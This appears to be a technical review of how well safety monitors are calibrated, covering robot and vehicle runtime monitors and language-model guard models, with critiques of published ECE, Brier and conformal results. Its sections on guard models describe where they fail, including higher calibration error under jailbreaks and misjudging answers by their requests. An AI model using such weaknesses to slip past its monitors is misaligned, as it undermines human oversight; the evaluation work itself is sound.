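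ψ × 0.5 + (1 − ψ) × p, where ψ = 4(p̂ − 0.5)².

Suppose workers become careless around a robot when its monitor shows a high probability of safety, and that probability would be 0.90 if they couldn't see the display. Showing them 0.90 lowers the true probability to 0.64, while showing about 0.78 makes the true probability match the report. A monitor that always reports about 0.78 in these cases is calibrated, but workers would be safer if they couldn't see it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that calibrated predictions are always achievable when predictions influence outcomes, but shows that they can settle at a poor equilibrium where they explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

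Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial to test whether using a model helps, with caregivers randomly assigned to see its predictions or not. A company could likewise give the monitor to a randomly chosen half of its warehouses and compare total losses from failures and halts between the two groups. The trial would measure the combined effect of the monitor and people's responses to it. A monitor that reduced losses could still be miscalibrated, so the company would also need audits before changing the threshold.

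## How well calibrated are safety monitors for robots and vehicles?

Researchers have tested most of the calibrated monitors for robots in simulators or on model cars. The monitor does not intervene in these tests, so researchers see how every run ends, whereas an operator who halts risky runs cannot see how they would have ended. Detailed calibration figures exist for three designs. One monitors the assumptions behind a formal safety proof, another looks up risks computed in advance, and the third predicts safety from camera images. Ivan Ruchkin co-wrote all three studies, so the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers.

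### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Formal verification can prove that a robot with a neural-network controller will stay safe, but only under assumptions, such as that the robot starts in a certain region, moves according to certain equations and has sensor errors within certain limits. Ruchkin and colleagues verify a system, build a monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' outputs into one estimate of the probability that all the assumptions hold. The proof guarantees safety when they hold, so the probability of safety is at least as high as the probability that the assumptions hold.

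They introduce the conservative calibration error (CCE) to measure the dangerous kind of mistake. It is the largest amount by which a report exceeds the true frequency:

CCE = max [p − P(E | p̂ = p)], over all reported values p.

A monitor is conservative if its CCE is zero or less. Monitor B's CCE is 0.10 because of its reports of 0.90. If a monitor's reports were all 0.05 too low, its CCE would be −0.05.

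They recalibrate each monitor with a weighted form of Platt scaling, which chooses the S-shaped curve g that minimizes

−Σ [(1 − λ) Y log g + λ (1 − Y) log(1 − g)],

where Y is 1 if the assumption held and 0 if it did not. A weight of λ = 0.5 gives ordinary Platt scaling. With λ = 0.8, trusting an assumption that fails counts four times as heavily as doubting one that holds. For cases with a true frequency of q, the loss is then lowest when the reported odds are a quarter of the true odds, so a frequency of 0.97 becomes a report of 0.89.

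The simplest way to combine two monitors is to multiply the probabilities they report. If one monitor reports a 0.9 probability that its assumption holds and the other reports 0.8, the product is 0.72. This is the correct probability that both assumptions hold if both reports are calibrated and the assumptions are independent. If the reports are calibrated but the assumptions are not independent, the true probability can be as low as 0.70, if the robot never violates both assumptions at once, or as high as 0.80, if it violates the first only when it also violates the second.

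### A bound on the combined error

Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined monitor's expected calibration error (ECE) for safety is at most

e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

Here e₁ is an upper bound on how often the real system stays safe in runs that the verified model cannot reproduce, and e₂ is the corresponding bound for runs that the model can reproduce but that violate the assumptions. The third term, e₃, is the combined monitor's ECE for the assumptions.

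This is because the system is always safe when the assumptions hold. The probability of safety therefore exceeds the probability that the assumptions hold only by the share of runs that violate the assumptions but still end safely. That share is at most e₁ + e₂, and e₃ accounts for the monitor's own error. Harmless violations make the monitor too cautious, never too confident, so its CCE for safety is no higher than its CCE for the assumptions.

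Independence matters only for e₃. Suppose the two monitors are never off by more than ε₁ and ε₂ at any reported value, and their reports have variances v₁ and v₂. For the product,

e₃ ≤ max[4ε₁ε₂, √(v₁v₂) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₁ε₂]

under three conditions:

- Given the combined report, the two assumptions are independent of each other.
- Given its own monitor's report, each assumption is independent of the combined report.
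- Knowing the combined report does not increase the variance of either monitor's report.

Multiplying the monitors' reports can give exactly the right probability that both assumptions hold, even when the assumptions are not independent given the combined report. Suppose the monitors report 1 and 0.5 in half the cases, and 0.5 and 1 in the other half, so the product is always 0.5. If the reports are correct in each half, both assumptions hold in 50 percent of cases. But each holds in 75 percent of cases overall, so independence would require both to hold in 0.75², or about 56 percent. Conditional independence makes the proof possible, but developers shouldn't use it to test whether multiplying is appropriate.

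### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. The mountain car is a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, here within 110 steps. The underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. For each system, a state monitor estimates whether the system started in, or is now in, a state that the proof covers, and a motion monitor checks whether recent measurements fit the equations of motion. The equations are wrong in about half of the car's runs, where the hill is steeper than assumed, and in about a third of the vehicle's runs, where a fin sticks.

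These are the errors in predicting safety with λ = 0.5:

| Monitor | Car, ECE | Car, CCE | Vehicle, ECE | Vehicle, CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Motion monitor | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

Multiplying the two monitors' reports roughly halved the ECE for the mountain car. For the underwater vehicle, the product's ECE was almost the same as the state monitor's, and the difference was much smaller than the variation between repeated tests. On both systems, the product ranked cases better than either monitor alone. The vehicle's results are less certain than 3,880 samples would suggest, because the samples come from only 194 runs.

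Logistic regression did at least as well on expected calibration error (ECE) as multiplying the two monitors' probabilities. But it requires records of both monitors running together, whereas separate teams can build and calibrate monitors whose probabilities will be multiplied.

Another of their theorems justifies squaring the product. If the product of the two monitors' reports is x, each report is at least x, since neither can exceed 1. If the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the independence conditions hold, each assumption then holds with probability at least x, and both hold with probability at least x², so reporting x² does not overstate that probability. For the underwater vehicle, squaring made the monitor conservative but raised the ECE from 0.107 to 0.239.

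Squaring the monitor's reports barely helped on the mountain car, lowering the CCE from 0.180 to 0.175. The overconfidence was in reports above 0.9, which squaring hardly changes. A CCE of 0.175 there means that at most about 83 percent of the cases with the highest reports ended safely. An operator who proceeds only when the reported probability of safety is above 0.98 would be relying on the monitor's least trustworthy reports.

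Setting λ to 0.8 didn't solve this problem either. The product's CCE for the car stayed at 0.176, while its ECE rose to 0.223. Ruchkin and colleagues found that the motion monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was 0.9 or more. The motion monitor's raw report is exactly 1 whenever the measurements fit the equations, and Platt scaling can't easily correct that because a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds.

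The experiments also show that the bound on e₃ is loose. Calculated from the measured maximum errors of the individual monitors, the bound exceeds 0.5 for the car and 0.8 for the vehicle, even without the variance term, while the measured values of e₃ were only 0.087 and 0.109. The experiments gave more support to the other part of the argument. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded only 18 percent of the time and the vehicle stayed safe only 6 percent of the time, so failure of the assumptions was a good sign of danger.

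### Working out the risks in advance

*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does most of its computing before the system runs. It divides the system's possible states into small cells and builds a simplified model of how the system moves between them. A model checker, a program that calculates probabilities over all the behaviours a model allows, then finds the chance of staying safe for a fixed number of steps from each cell. Because a cell covers many real states, the model often allows several next cells, and the model checker assumes the least safe one. The results go into a table.

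While the system runs, a state estimator gives a probability for each state, and the monitor averages the table's entries, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a water tank has a 0.7 chance of being at a level where the table gives a 0.99 probability of safety, and a 0.3 chance of being at a level where the table gives 0.80. The monitor reports 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.933.

Cleaveland and colleagues set out to prove that such a monitor is conservative if three conditions hold:

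- The simplified model never gives a higher probability of safety than the real system has from the same state.
- The state estimator is calibrated, so that a state to which it gives probability p is the true one a fraction p of the time.
- Once the true state is known, the monitor's report carries no further information about safety.

They can't prove that their models meet the condition on the simplified model. The part that describes motion is designed to overestimate danger, but the part that describes sensing and state estimation uses error rates from simulations, so it reflects average behaviour.

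Their condition on the state estimator also seems too weak for the theorem. It covers each state separately, but the proof requires the whole set of probabilities to be right whenever the monitor gives a particular report. Suppose a system has states a, b and c, whose chances of staying safe are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the following situations are equally common.

| States reported as equally likely | True state | Monitor's report | True chance of safety |
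|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | 0.9 | 1 |
| b and c | b | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| c and a | c | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When the estimator gives a state a 50 percent chance, that state is the true state half the time, so the estimator meets the condition. But when the monitor reports a 0.8 chance of safety, the true chance is only 0.6. The theorem does hold if each full set of probabilities is calibrated, as it would be for an ideal Bayesian estimator with a correct model.

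They tested the method on two simulated water tanks that drain constantly, with a controller that can refill only one at a time. The monitor predicts whether either tank will run dry or overflow in the next ten steps. Filling the table required checking 51,005 starting conditions and took about 24 hours on a server. Of 500 trials of 50 steps each, 74 ended with an empty or overflowing tank.

| State used by the monitor | ECE | Part of ECE from overstated safety | Brier score |
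|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.0292 |
| Full set of probabilities | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0275 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.0273 |

Using all the state probabilities cut the ECE to about a sixth of what it was with a single estimate. These errors are small partly because failures are rare. With 74 failures, only about 3 percent of the moments in the trials were within ten steps of a failure. Always predicting the base rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.03, not much worse than that of any of these monitors. An ECE of 0.0157 is also large relative to a typical risk of 0.03.

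The monitor that is given the true state checks the simplified model, because sensor errors can't affect it. Its reports were conservative in every group of at least 50 samples, which is good evidence for the model. The slight overstatement of safety in the table presumably comes from smaller groups, where chance has more influence. But the model and the test data came from the same simulator, so the test can't show what happens when a real pump behaves differently.

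### Predicting safety from camera images

Mao and colleagues assume much less. They use only recordings of images, control commands and outcomes, without equations of motion or a model of the camera. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a forecaster predicts those numbers k steps ahead, and an evaluator classifies the predicted situation as safe or unsafe. They call this a composite predictor, as opposed to a monolithic predictor, which goes directly from recent images to a classification.

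They used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that must not cross into the opposite lane. (The earlier *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* covered only the two simulations.) For each predictor, they tried seven recalibration methods on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest ECE. Here are some of the results at the longest horizons:

| System and horizon | Predictor | ECE before | ECE after |
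|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 steps | Monolithic, image network | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Cart pole, 30 steps | Monolithic, image network | 0.739 | 0.006 |
| Cart pole, 30 steps | Composite, two-way recurrent | 0.464 | 0.142 |
| Physical car, 90 steps | Monolithic, image network | 0.280 | 0.075 |
| Physical car, 90 steps | Monolithic, recurrent | 0.334 | 0.208 |
| Physical car, 90 steps | Monolithic, two-way recurrent | 0.271 | 0.235 |
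| Physical car, 90 steps | Composite, recurrent | 0.243 | 0.032 |

A recurrent network processes images in order, and a two-way recurrent network also processes them in reverse. Recalibration worked very well in most of the simulations but unevenly on the physical car. With an ECE of 0.2, a monitor's probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on average, which is too large an error for deciding whether a risk is above or below 2 percent.

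Mao and colleagues repeated training cases until safe and unsafe ones were equally common. A network trained this way gives the wrong odds wherever the real base rate is not 50 percent, so part of the improvement from recalibration may come from correcting that error.

Some of the published numbers can't be right. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, but before recalibration the image network for the cart pole has a Brier score of 0.1895 and an ECE of 0.7393, whose square is 0.547. In the latest version of the paper, 8 of the 144 pairs of ECE and Brier score are impossible. Six are from before recalibration, so they affect only the size of the improvement. The other two are from after recalibration on the physical car, where the evidence was already weakest.

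Other figures look too good. A composite predictor for the racing car has an ECE of 0.0002 at two horizons after recalibration. With 60,000 test samples in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated predictor of similar accuracy would typically have an ECE of about 0.003 by chance. The smallest values in the table deserve little weight until someone recomputes them, though none of this proves that recalibration failed.

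### What the conformal bounds cover

Mao and colleagues also use conformal prediction to attach an error bound to each report. This method uses the errors on past cases to set a limit for the next one. Suppose we have 99 past errors and the next case is exchangeable with the past cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past error.

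To apply this to probabilities, they sort held-out cases into bins with equal numbers of cases. From each bin they repeatedly draw N cases at random, with replacement, and record the gap between the average reported probability and the share of safe outcomes. They set the bin's bound c to a high quantile of these gaps and replace each reported probability p̂ in the bin with the interval from p̂ − c to p̂ + c.

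In tests with a target of 95 percent, the bounds contained the measured error 96.2 percent of the time for the racing car, 96.1 percent for the cart pole and 98.5 percent for the physical car. The average bounds were 0.092, 0.041 and 0.063, respectively. These tests used a horizon of 18 steps, shorter than any horizon in the ECE results for either car.

The bound has good coverage, though it covers the wrong quantity for an operator with a single robot. Mao and colleagues set out to bound the error in the probability of safety given particular images, but their theorem bounds the gap between two averages over a resampled bin. The earlier monitor reports 0.90 both by day and by night, when the true figures are 0.99 and 0.81. The averages match, so the bound can be very small even though every report is off by 0.09.

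The width of the interval also depends on N, which the developer chooses. For a calibrated report of 0.90, drawing 100 cases at a time gives a bound of about 0.06 and drawing 10,000 gives about 0.006, though neither adds new data.

Resampling also can't reveal failures that the original data lack. If a monitor reports 1 for cases with a true probability of 0.98, there is a 13 percent chance that 100 held-out cases will all end safely. Every resample would then show a gap of zero, and the interval would run from 1 to 1. Mao and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the binned data set. The intervals describe the monitor's average performance on that data set, so an operator shouldn't read them as limits on the risk of the next run.

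### When the images change

A composite predictor evaluates images or states that its own forecaster has produced, and these can differ from real ones. Mao and colleagues adapt the evaluator to each new image without knowing the outcome. They make several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and average the evaluator's probabilities across them. They then adjust the evaluator slightly to reduce the entropy of that average, which favours predictions that are confident and consistent across the copies.

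On distorted images from the racing car, this adaptation cut the share of unsafe situations labelled "safe" from 53 to 7 percent. The share fell from 22 to 17 percent for the cart pole and from 18 to 9 percent for the physical car. Each test used 500 images. But Mao and colleagues scored the adapted evaluator only on its labels and did not measure its ECE. Lower entropy means probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so adaptation could improve the labels while making the probabilities more overconfident. A correction fitted to the original evaluator may also not suit the adapted one.

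A later study from the same laboratory did measure calibration under changed conditions. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, drove a small physical car in darkness, with blurred images, with disturbed steering and throttle commands, and with delays in processing. Their calibration data included none of these faults. The average ECE across the four was:

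| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.274 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.233 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Best earlier method for changed conditions | 0.184 |
| New method | 0.116 |

The new method averages the predictions for nine versions of each image and then applies temperature scaling with a temperature that rises as conditions become stranger:

T = T₀ × exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ).

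Here T₀ is the normal temperature for that horizon, ρ measures how badly a network trained on normal driving reconstructs the recent images, and δ measures how unusual the car's motion and commands are. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. Mao, Wu and colleagues expected to need δ for faults in steering and timing, but leaving it out made no difference to the average ECE. A car with faulty steering soon drifts to places where its images look unusual too.

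Raising the temperature isn't always cautious, because it also moves low probabilities of safety up towards 0.50. At a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.10 rises to 0.25. When a strange image raises the temperature, the monitor therefore reports a higher probability of safety for situations it had rated as dangerous.

Even in normal driving, the new method's ECE was 0.121, higher than many of the figures in the 2025 study. The two studies define safety differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but how they divided their data may also matter. Mao, Wu and colleagues kept each driving sequence whole, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a random split would put near-copies of the test images into the training set. The 2025 study describes its samples as independent runs. That is easy to arrange in a simulator, but its physical car supplied more than 10,000 labelled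 images, and it is unlikely that each came from a separate run. If many came from the same runs, the test was easier than one using independent runs.

### Do chances suit these robots better than labels?

Mao and colleagues conclude that when a robot's future is very uncertain, it is better to predict the chance of safety than a label. Their main evidence is that as the horizon grows, the labels become less reliable but the recalibrated probabilities stay well calibrated. For the racing car, the image network's F1 score, which measures how well its "safe" labels match the truly safe cases, fell from 88 percent at 60 steps to 74 percent at 180. After recalibration, its ECE was 0.008 at 60 steps and 0.009 at 180.

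This comparison doesn't settle the question, because a monitor that always predicts the base rate would be perfectly calibrated. A fairer test would compare the Brier score of the calibrated chances with that of the base rate. It would also compare the total losses of operators with various costs when they use the labels and when they use the chances. Even the original comparison is unconvincing for the physical car. At 90 steps, neither the labels nor the chances from the monolithic recurrent network were good, with an F1 score of 70 percent and an ECE of 0.21 after recalibration.

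A calibrated probability may give an operator little information, as the 2026 results illustrate. In darkness, the predictor's AUC for safety 50 steps ahead was 0.547, barely better than guessing. About 63 percent of those frames were safe, so a calibrated version would report a probability close to 0.63 almost every time.

The conclusion is still reasonable, but for a different reason. Someone who should proceed only above 0.98 can't use a label with a fixed cut-off of 0.50, but can at least see that a reported probability of 0.63 is too low.

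### Limits on missed dangers

Several newer monitors provide guarantees other than calibration. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each path a self-driving car proposes and limits the probability of missing an unsafe path. It gives more weight to past examples that resemble the current scene, and it calibrates "safe" and "unsafe" separately because unsafe paths are rarer.

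Even with a limit on misses, the chance that an unflagged path is unsafe depends on how common unsafe paths are. Suppose a monitor misses 5 percent of unsafe paths and wrongly flags 20 percent of safe ones. If 10 percent of all paths are unsafe, 0.7 percent of the unflagged ones are unsafe. If half of all paths are unsafe, 5.9 percent of the unflagged ones are. An operator who wants to weigh the risk against the downsides of halting still needs the probability that a path is unsafe.

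A guarantee that holds at a single moment may not hold over a whole run. *SentryVLA* (2026), which scores the actions a robot might take next, gives a conformal guarantee only for an individual candidate action. The guarantee doesn't cover the action the robot selects, because picking the best score favours candidates whose scores are too good. It also doesn't cover a full sequence of actions. If errors were independent, a bound that held for 95 percent of single actions would hold throughout only about 8 percent of 50-action tasks.

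*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with the second problem by taking one score per past run instead of one per frame. The monitor then has a chosen probability of detecting every moment in a new run when a specified condition holds. This guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the past ones, so it can fail when the lighting or the robot changes.

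In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use the calibrated estimate only to rank possible actions. A separate program with exact data on the robot's shape, speed and stopping distance blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule. In a simulation with a robot arm, adding calibration to the training objective cut the ECE by a factor of 3.5. The full system missed 14 percent of collisions, compared with 21 percent for the baseline. They describe this comparison as "at matched recall", which is puzzling because recall normally means the share of collisions detected, and that share differs between the two systems. An error in the learned estimate can't make the robot take an action that the rules forbid. But the rules depend on accurate data about the robot and its surroundings, so an unexpected load or an obstacle in a blind spot can still cause a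 collision.

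## How well calibrated are safety monitors for language models?

Safety monitors for language models predict at least three events: that a finished text breaks a content policy, that an unfinished answer will end unsafely, or that a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that a mistake in it could do serious harm.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the model refuses such requests 95 percent of the time. A monitor that judges requests should report a risk near 1, because the request itself breaks the policy. A monitor that predicts whether the model's answer will be unsafe should report 0.05. Once the model has refused, a monitor that judges the finished answer should report 0, though the conversation is still high-stakes. A score calibrated for one of these events can therefore be badly miscalibrated for another.

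Deciding whether a text is unsafe takes judgement, unlike deciding whether a robot has hit something. The labels come from paid annotators, the people who built the data set or another language model, and a monitor can only be calibrated relative to those judgements. Most of these monitors report the risk, 1 − p̂, which is the probability of the unsafe outcome.

### Guard models in 2024

A guard model is a language model trained to read a request or an answer and output a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that label, divided by the total probability it assigns to both labels.

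*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public data sets. It measured the calibration of each model's confidence in its chosen label, which is a weaker property than calibration of the probability of safety. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for classifying requests (WildGuard) and 0.114 for classifying answers (MD-Judge).

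The ranking of guards on requests depends on two of the seven data sets behind that average, which contain only unsafe requests. A guard that called everything unsafe with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on them. Without those two, WildGuard's average rises to 0.181, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive has the lowest, at 0.155.

Liu and colleagues concluded that guard models tend to be overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels with more than 90 percent confidence. Their calibration error was larger under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Under jailbreaks, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.349 to 0.693 for requests and from 0.121 to 0.308 for answers.

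Overconfidence can't explain all of WildGuard's ECE of 0.349, unless that figure or its F1 score of 0.928 is mistaken. In any bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong labels, so overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the overall error rate. If WildGuard caught h unsafe requests and gave w wrong labels, its F1 is 2h/(2h + w), so w is about 0.155h and at most 13.4 percent of its labels were wrong. At least 0.215 of the ECE must then come from labels that were right more often than their confidence implied.

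Llama Guard 3's "safe" labels would be risky for an operator to rely on, because on the WildGuardMix test requests they were wrong much more often than its "unsafe" labels. The model missed 34.9 percent of the 754 unsafe requests and flagged 4.4 percent of the 971 safe ones. As a result, 22 percent of the requests it labeled safe were unsafe, while 8 percent of those it labeled unsafe were safe.

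But 44 percent of those test requests were unsafe, which is probably far more than most services see. If 1 percent of requests were unsafe and the guard's error rates stayed the same, the guard would overstate danger instead of safety, because 87 percent of the requests it called unsafe would be harmless and only 0.4 percent of those it called safe would be unsafe.

### Corrections that helped a little

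Liu and colleagues tried three corrections. Temperature scaling, fitted on one small data set and applied to the others, lowered the average ECE on answers for eight of the nine guards, usually by only 0.02 or 0.03. It worked better when fitted on cases from the data set being scored. For Llama Guard on WildGuardMix requests, a temperature fitted on the small data set cut the ECE from 0.286 to 0.260, while one fitted on 100 WildGuardMix cases cut it to 0.199.

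The second method, contextual calibration, needs no labelled cases. The developer gives the guard a blank request, then divides its later probabilities by the ones it gave for the blank. This lowered the average ECE on requests for five of the six guards that can judge them, but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241.

WildGuard gives a blank request a 0.995 probability of being safe, so the correction divides the odds of safety by 199, which lowers a 0.99 probability of safety to 0.33. The correction reduced the ECE from 0.063 to 0.001 on one of the sets with only unsafe requests, but raised it from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation set, where most requests are safe. A correction of this form should adjust for the base rate, and the probability for a blank request is a poor estimate of it.

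The third correction, batch calibration, estimates the guard's bias from a batch of unlabelled cases. On requests, it did worse than contextual calibration for most guards. Liu and colleagues suspect that the unequal numbers of safe and unsafe cases skewed this estimate.

### Newer guard models

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard called LLaDA-Guard that works in the opposite direction. Instead of predicting a label from a text, it measures how well the text fits each label. It hides 15 percent of the words and estimates how probable the hidden words are if the text is unsafe and if it is safe. It does this three times for each label and computes

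s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

The reported risk is σ(s), where σ is the S-shaped function used in logistic regression. This formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If 1 percent of texts are unsafe, a reported risk of 0.90 should become 0.08.

They compared it with 12 other guards. The table gives the averages for six of the 13. AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones, and higher is better.

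| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.927 | 0.0875 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.873 | 0.0951 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.927 | 0.1091 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard | 0.906 | 0.1263 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.841 | 0.1274 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.941 | 0.1384 | 0.48 |

Of these six monitors, Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but had the least reliable probabilities. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times as high, which means some of its wrong answers had a confidence very close to 1. Their ECEs can still be close because ECE barely changes when the confidence of a wrong answer rises from 0.99 to 0.99999.

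LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE, but its lead is small, and it has the lowest ECE on only one of the seven data sets. Its average is still the lowest without the one data set that contains only harmless requests.

The guards' ranking varied widely between data sets. On OpenAI's moderation set, the largest ShieldGemma guard had an ECE of 0.061 and Qwen3Guard had 0.269. On BeaverTails, a set of answers to harmful questions, ShieldGemma had 0.355 and Qwen3Guard had 0.120. This is probably partly because "unsafe" means something different in each set. Lek and colleagues gave the same label to harmful, toxic and policy-violating texts and to requests that a model should refuse. There is no reason to expect a guard calibrated for one company's policy to be calibrated for another's.

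Published ECE figures for the same guard also disagree. On three sets of requests that both studies used, Liu and colleagues report ECEs of 0.139, 0.145 and 0.139 for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues report 0.071, 0.077 and 0.077. Differences in the guard's instructions or in how its output is converted to a probability could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, an ECE from one study is weak evidence of the ECE an operator will get with their own setup.

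### Errors made with high confidence

Lek and colleagues also report an overconfident error rate, the share of all test cases that a guard labels wrongly with more than 90 percent confidence. If a guard mislabels 60 of 1,000 texts and has more than 90 percent confidence in 40 of those labels, the rate is 4 percent. LLaDA-Guard had a low overconfident error rate and a low ECE, while Qwen3Guard was substantially higher on both.

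The measure counts mistakes that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, because operators usually send reviewers only doubtful cases. But it doesn't measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated guard that always reports a confidence of 0.95 is wrong 5 percent of the time, so its rate is 5 percent, while a guard that never reports more than 0.90 has a rate of zero, however often it is wrong. The rate also counts a harmless request blocked with high confidence the same as a dangerous one allowed with high confidence.

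### When the score says little

General-purpose language models can also act as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six of them on a balanced combination of seven benchmarks and found that all six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but didn't change any labels. One model still flagged 85 percent of the harmless content, and another still missed 54 percent of the harmful content.

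Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a label can assign nearly every case a score of 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text. The one that outputs only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, or 0.015 after temperature scaling. For the one that reasons first, 99.8 percent of the scores were at 0 or 1. Presumably the written reasoning has already determined the label, so the label's probability no longer reflects any doubt about the case. This leaves an operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1 percent of harmless texts, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

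A score can also reflect the wrong event, such as whether the request is unsafe when the monitor was asked about the answer. Liu and colleagues had three Llama Guard models judge a blank answer, which can't be unsafe. The average probability of "safe" was 62 to 63 percent after safe requests and 16 to 29 percent after unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues tested newer guards by attaching the same safe answer to a safe request and to an unsafe one. With the unsafe request, Qwen3Guard called the answer unsafe 42 percentage points more often, WildGuard 31 points more often, and LLaDA-Guard 6 points more often. The increase was close to zero for two guards that have separate instructions for requests and answers.

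This kind of error does the most harm when the model has correctly refused. A guard that assigns a high risk to a refusal may be well calibrated for the request, but an operator who relied on that score would block a safe answer.

### Predicting how an answer will end

A monitor that waits for the finished answer can't stop it early. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, instead estimate the risk after the first few tokens. At that point the same opening can lead to a safe answer or an unsafe one. Their method has four steps:

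1. A language model starts to answer a request and stops after 5 to 15 tokens.
2. From that point, the model finishes the answer 16 times, choosing its words at random according to its own probabilities.
3. A judge model called CalibEval labels each of the 16 answers safe or unsafe. The unsafe share is the training target, so 4 unsafe answers give a target of 0.25.
4. ProbGuard learns to predict the target from the request and the opening. For each token of the opening, it receives the 50 most probable candidates, weighted by their probabilities, instead of only the token chosen.

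A developer can restart a language model's answer from exactly the same state many times. The share of those answers that are unsafe therefore estimates the risk for that individual case instead of for a group of similar ones. Robots rarely allow this, because nobody can send a real robot down the same aisle 16 times from exactly the same state.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard with three language models and three sets of requests. With Qwen3-8B and the PKU data set, ProbGuard's ECE after ten tokens was 0.0249. The strongest baseline, a version of Qwen3Guard that checks answers as the model writes them, had an ECE of 0.0979. ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine combinations of model and request set and the lowest ECE in eight, although Huang and colleagues describe its calibration as the best in all nine. In the remaining combination, ProbGuard's ECE was 0.0989 and another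 monitor's was 0.0942.

### What the ProbGuard comparison measures

Huang and colleagues compute the Brier score against the unsafe share of 16 answers, so it isn't comparable with ordinary Brier scores. Let r be the true risk for a given opening, r̂ the estimate, U a single outcome (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe) and F the share among 16 answers. Then

E[(r̂ − U)²] = E[(r̂ − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)], and
E[(r̂ − F)²] = E[(r̂ − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)]/16.

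Averaging over 16 answers removes most of the chance variation. Huang and colleagues found that shares based on 16 answers typically differed by 0.07 from those based on 128. This implies that r(1 − r) averages about 0.07 to 0.09, depending on whether the 128 answers include the 16.

On single outcomes, ProbGuard's Brier score would therefore be about 0.08 to 0.10 instead of the published 0.0141, and the strongest baseline's would be about 0.18 to 0.20 instead of 0.1151. ProbGuard would still be clearly better, but by a factor of two instead of eight. Using shares is a sensible way to measure how close the estimates are to the true risk. It doesn't distort the ECE in this way, because the ECE already averages over many cases.

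The baselines were also at a disadvantage because developers built many of them to judge finished answers. The first ten tokens of a reply to a harmful request add little information to the request. Llama Guard 3's ECE of 0.42 in the same test doesn't show how well it judges finished answers. A fairer comparison would first recalibrate every baseline for the new event on held-out cases.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that most of the gain comes from training on the right event. They trained a version that receives only the chosen tokens, without the probabilities of the alternatives. Its ECE was lower than the full version's for Qwen3-8B (0.0179 against 0.0249) and slightly lower for Gemma 2 (0.0058 against 0.0070), but higher for Llama 3 (0.0409 against 0.0275). Including the probabilities improved the Brier score for all three models, though only a little compared with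 the gap to the baselines.

### The judge's mistakes become part of the target

ProbGuard learns to predict what CalibEval will say. On a test set with labels from the data set's own annotations, CalibEval recognized 94.4 percent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the safe ones. If those errors were spread evenly, a true risk of r would give an average target of

0.944r + 0.058(1 − r).

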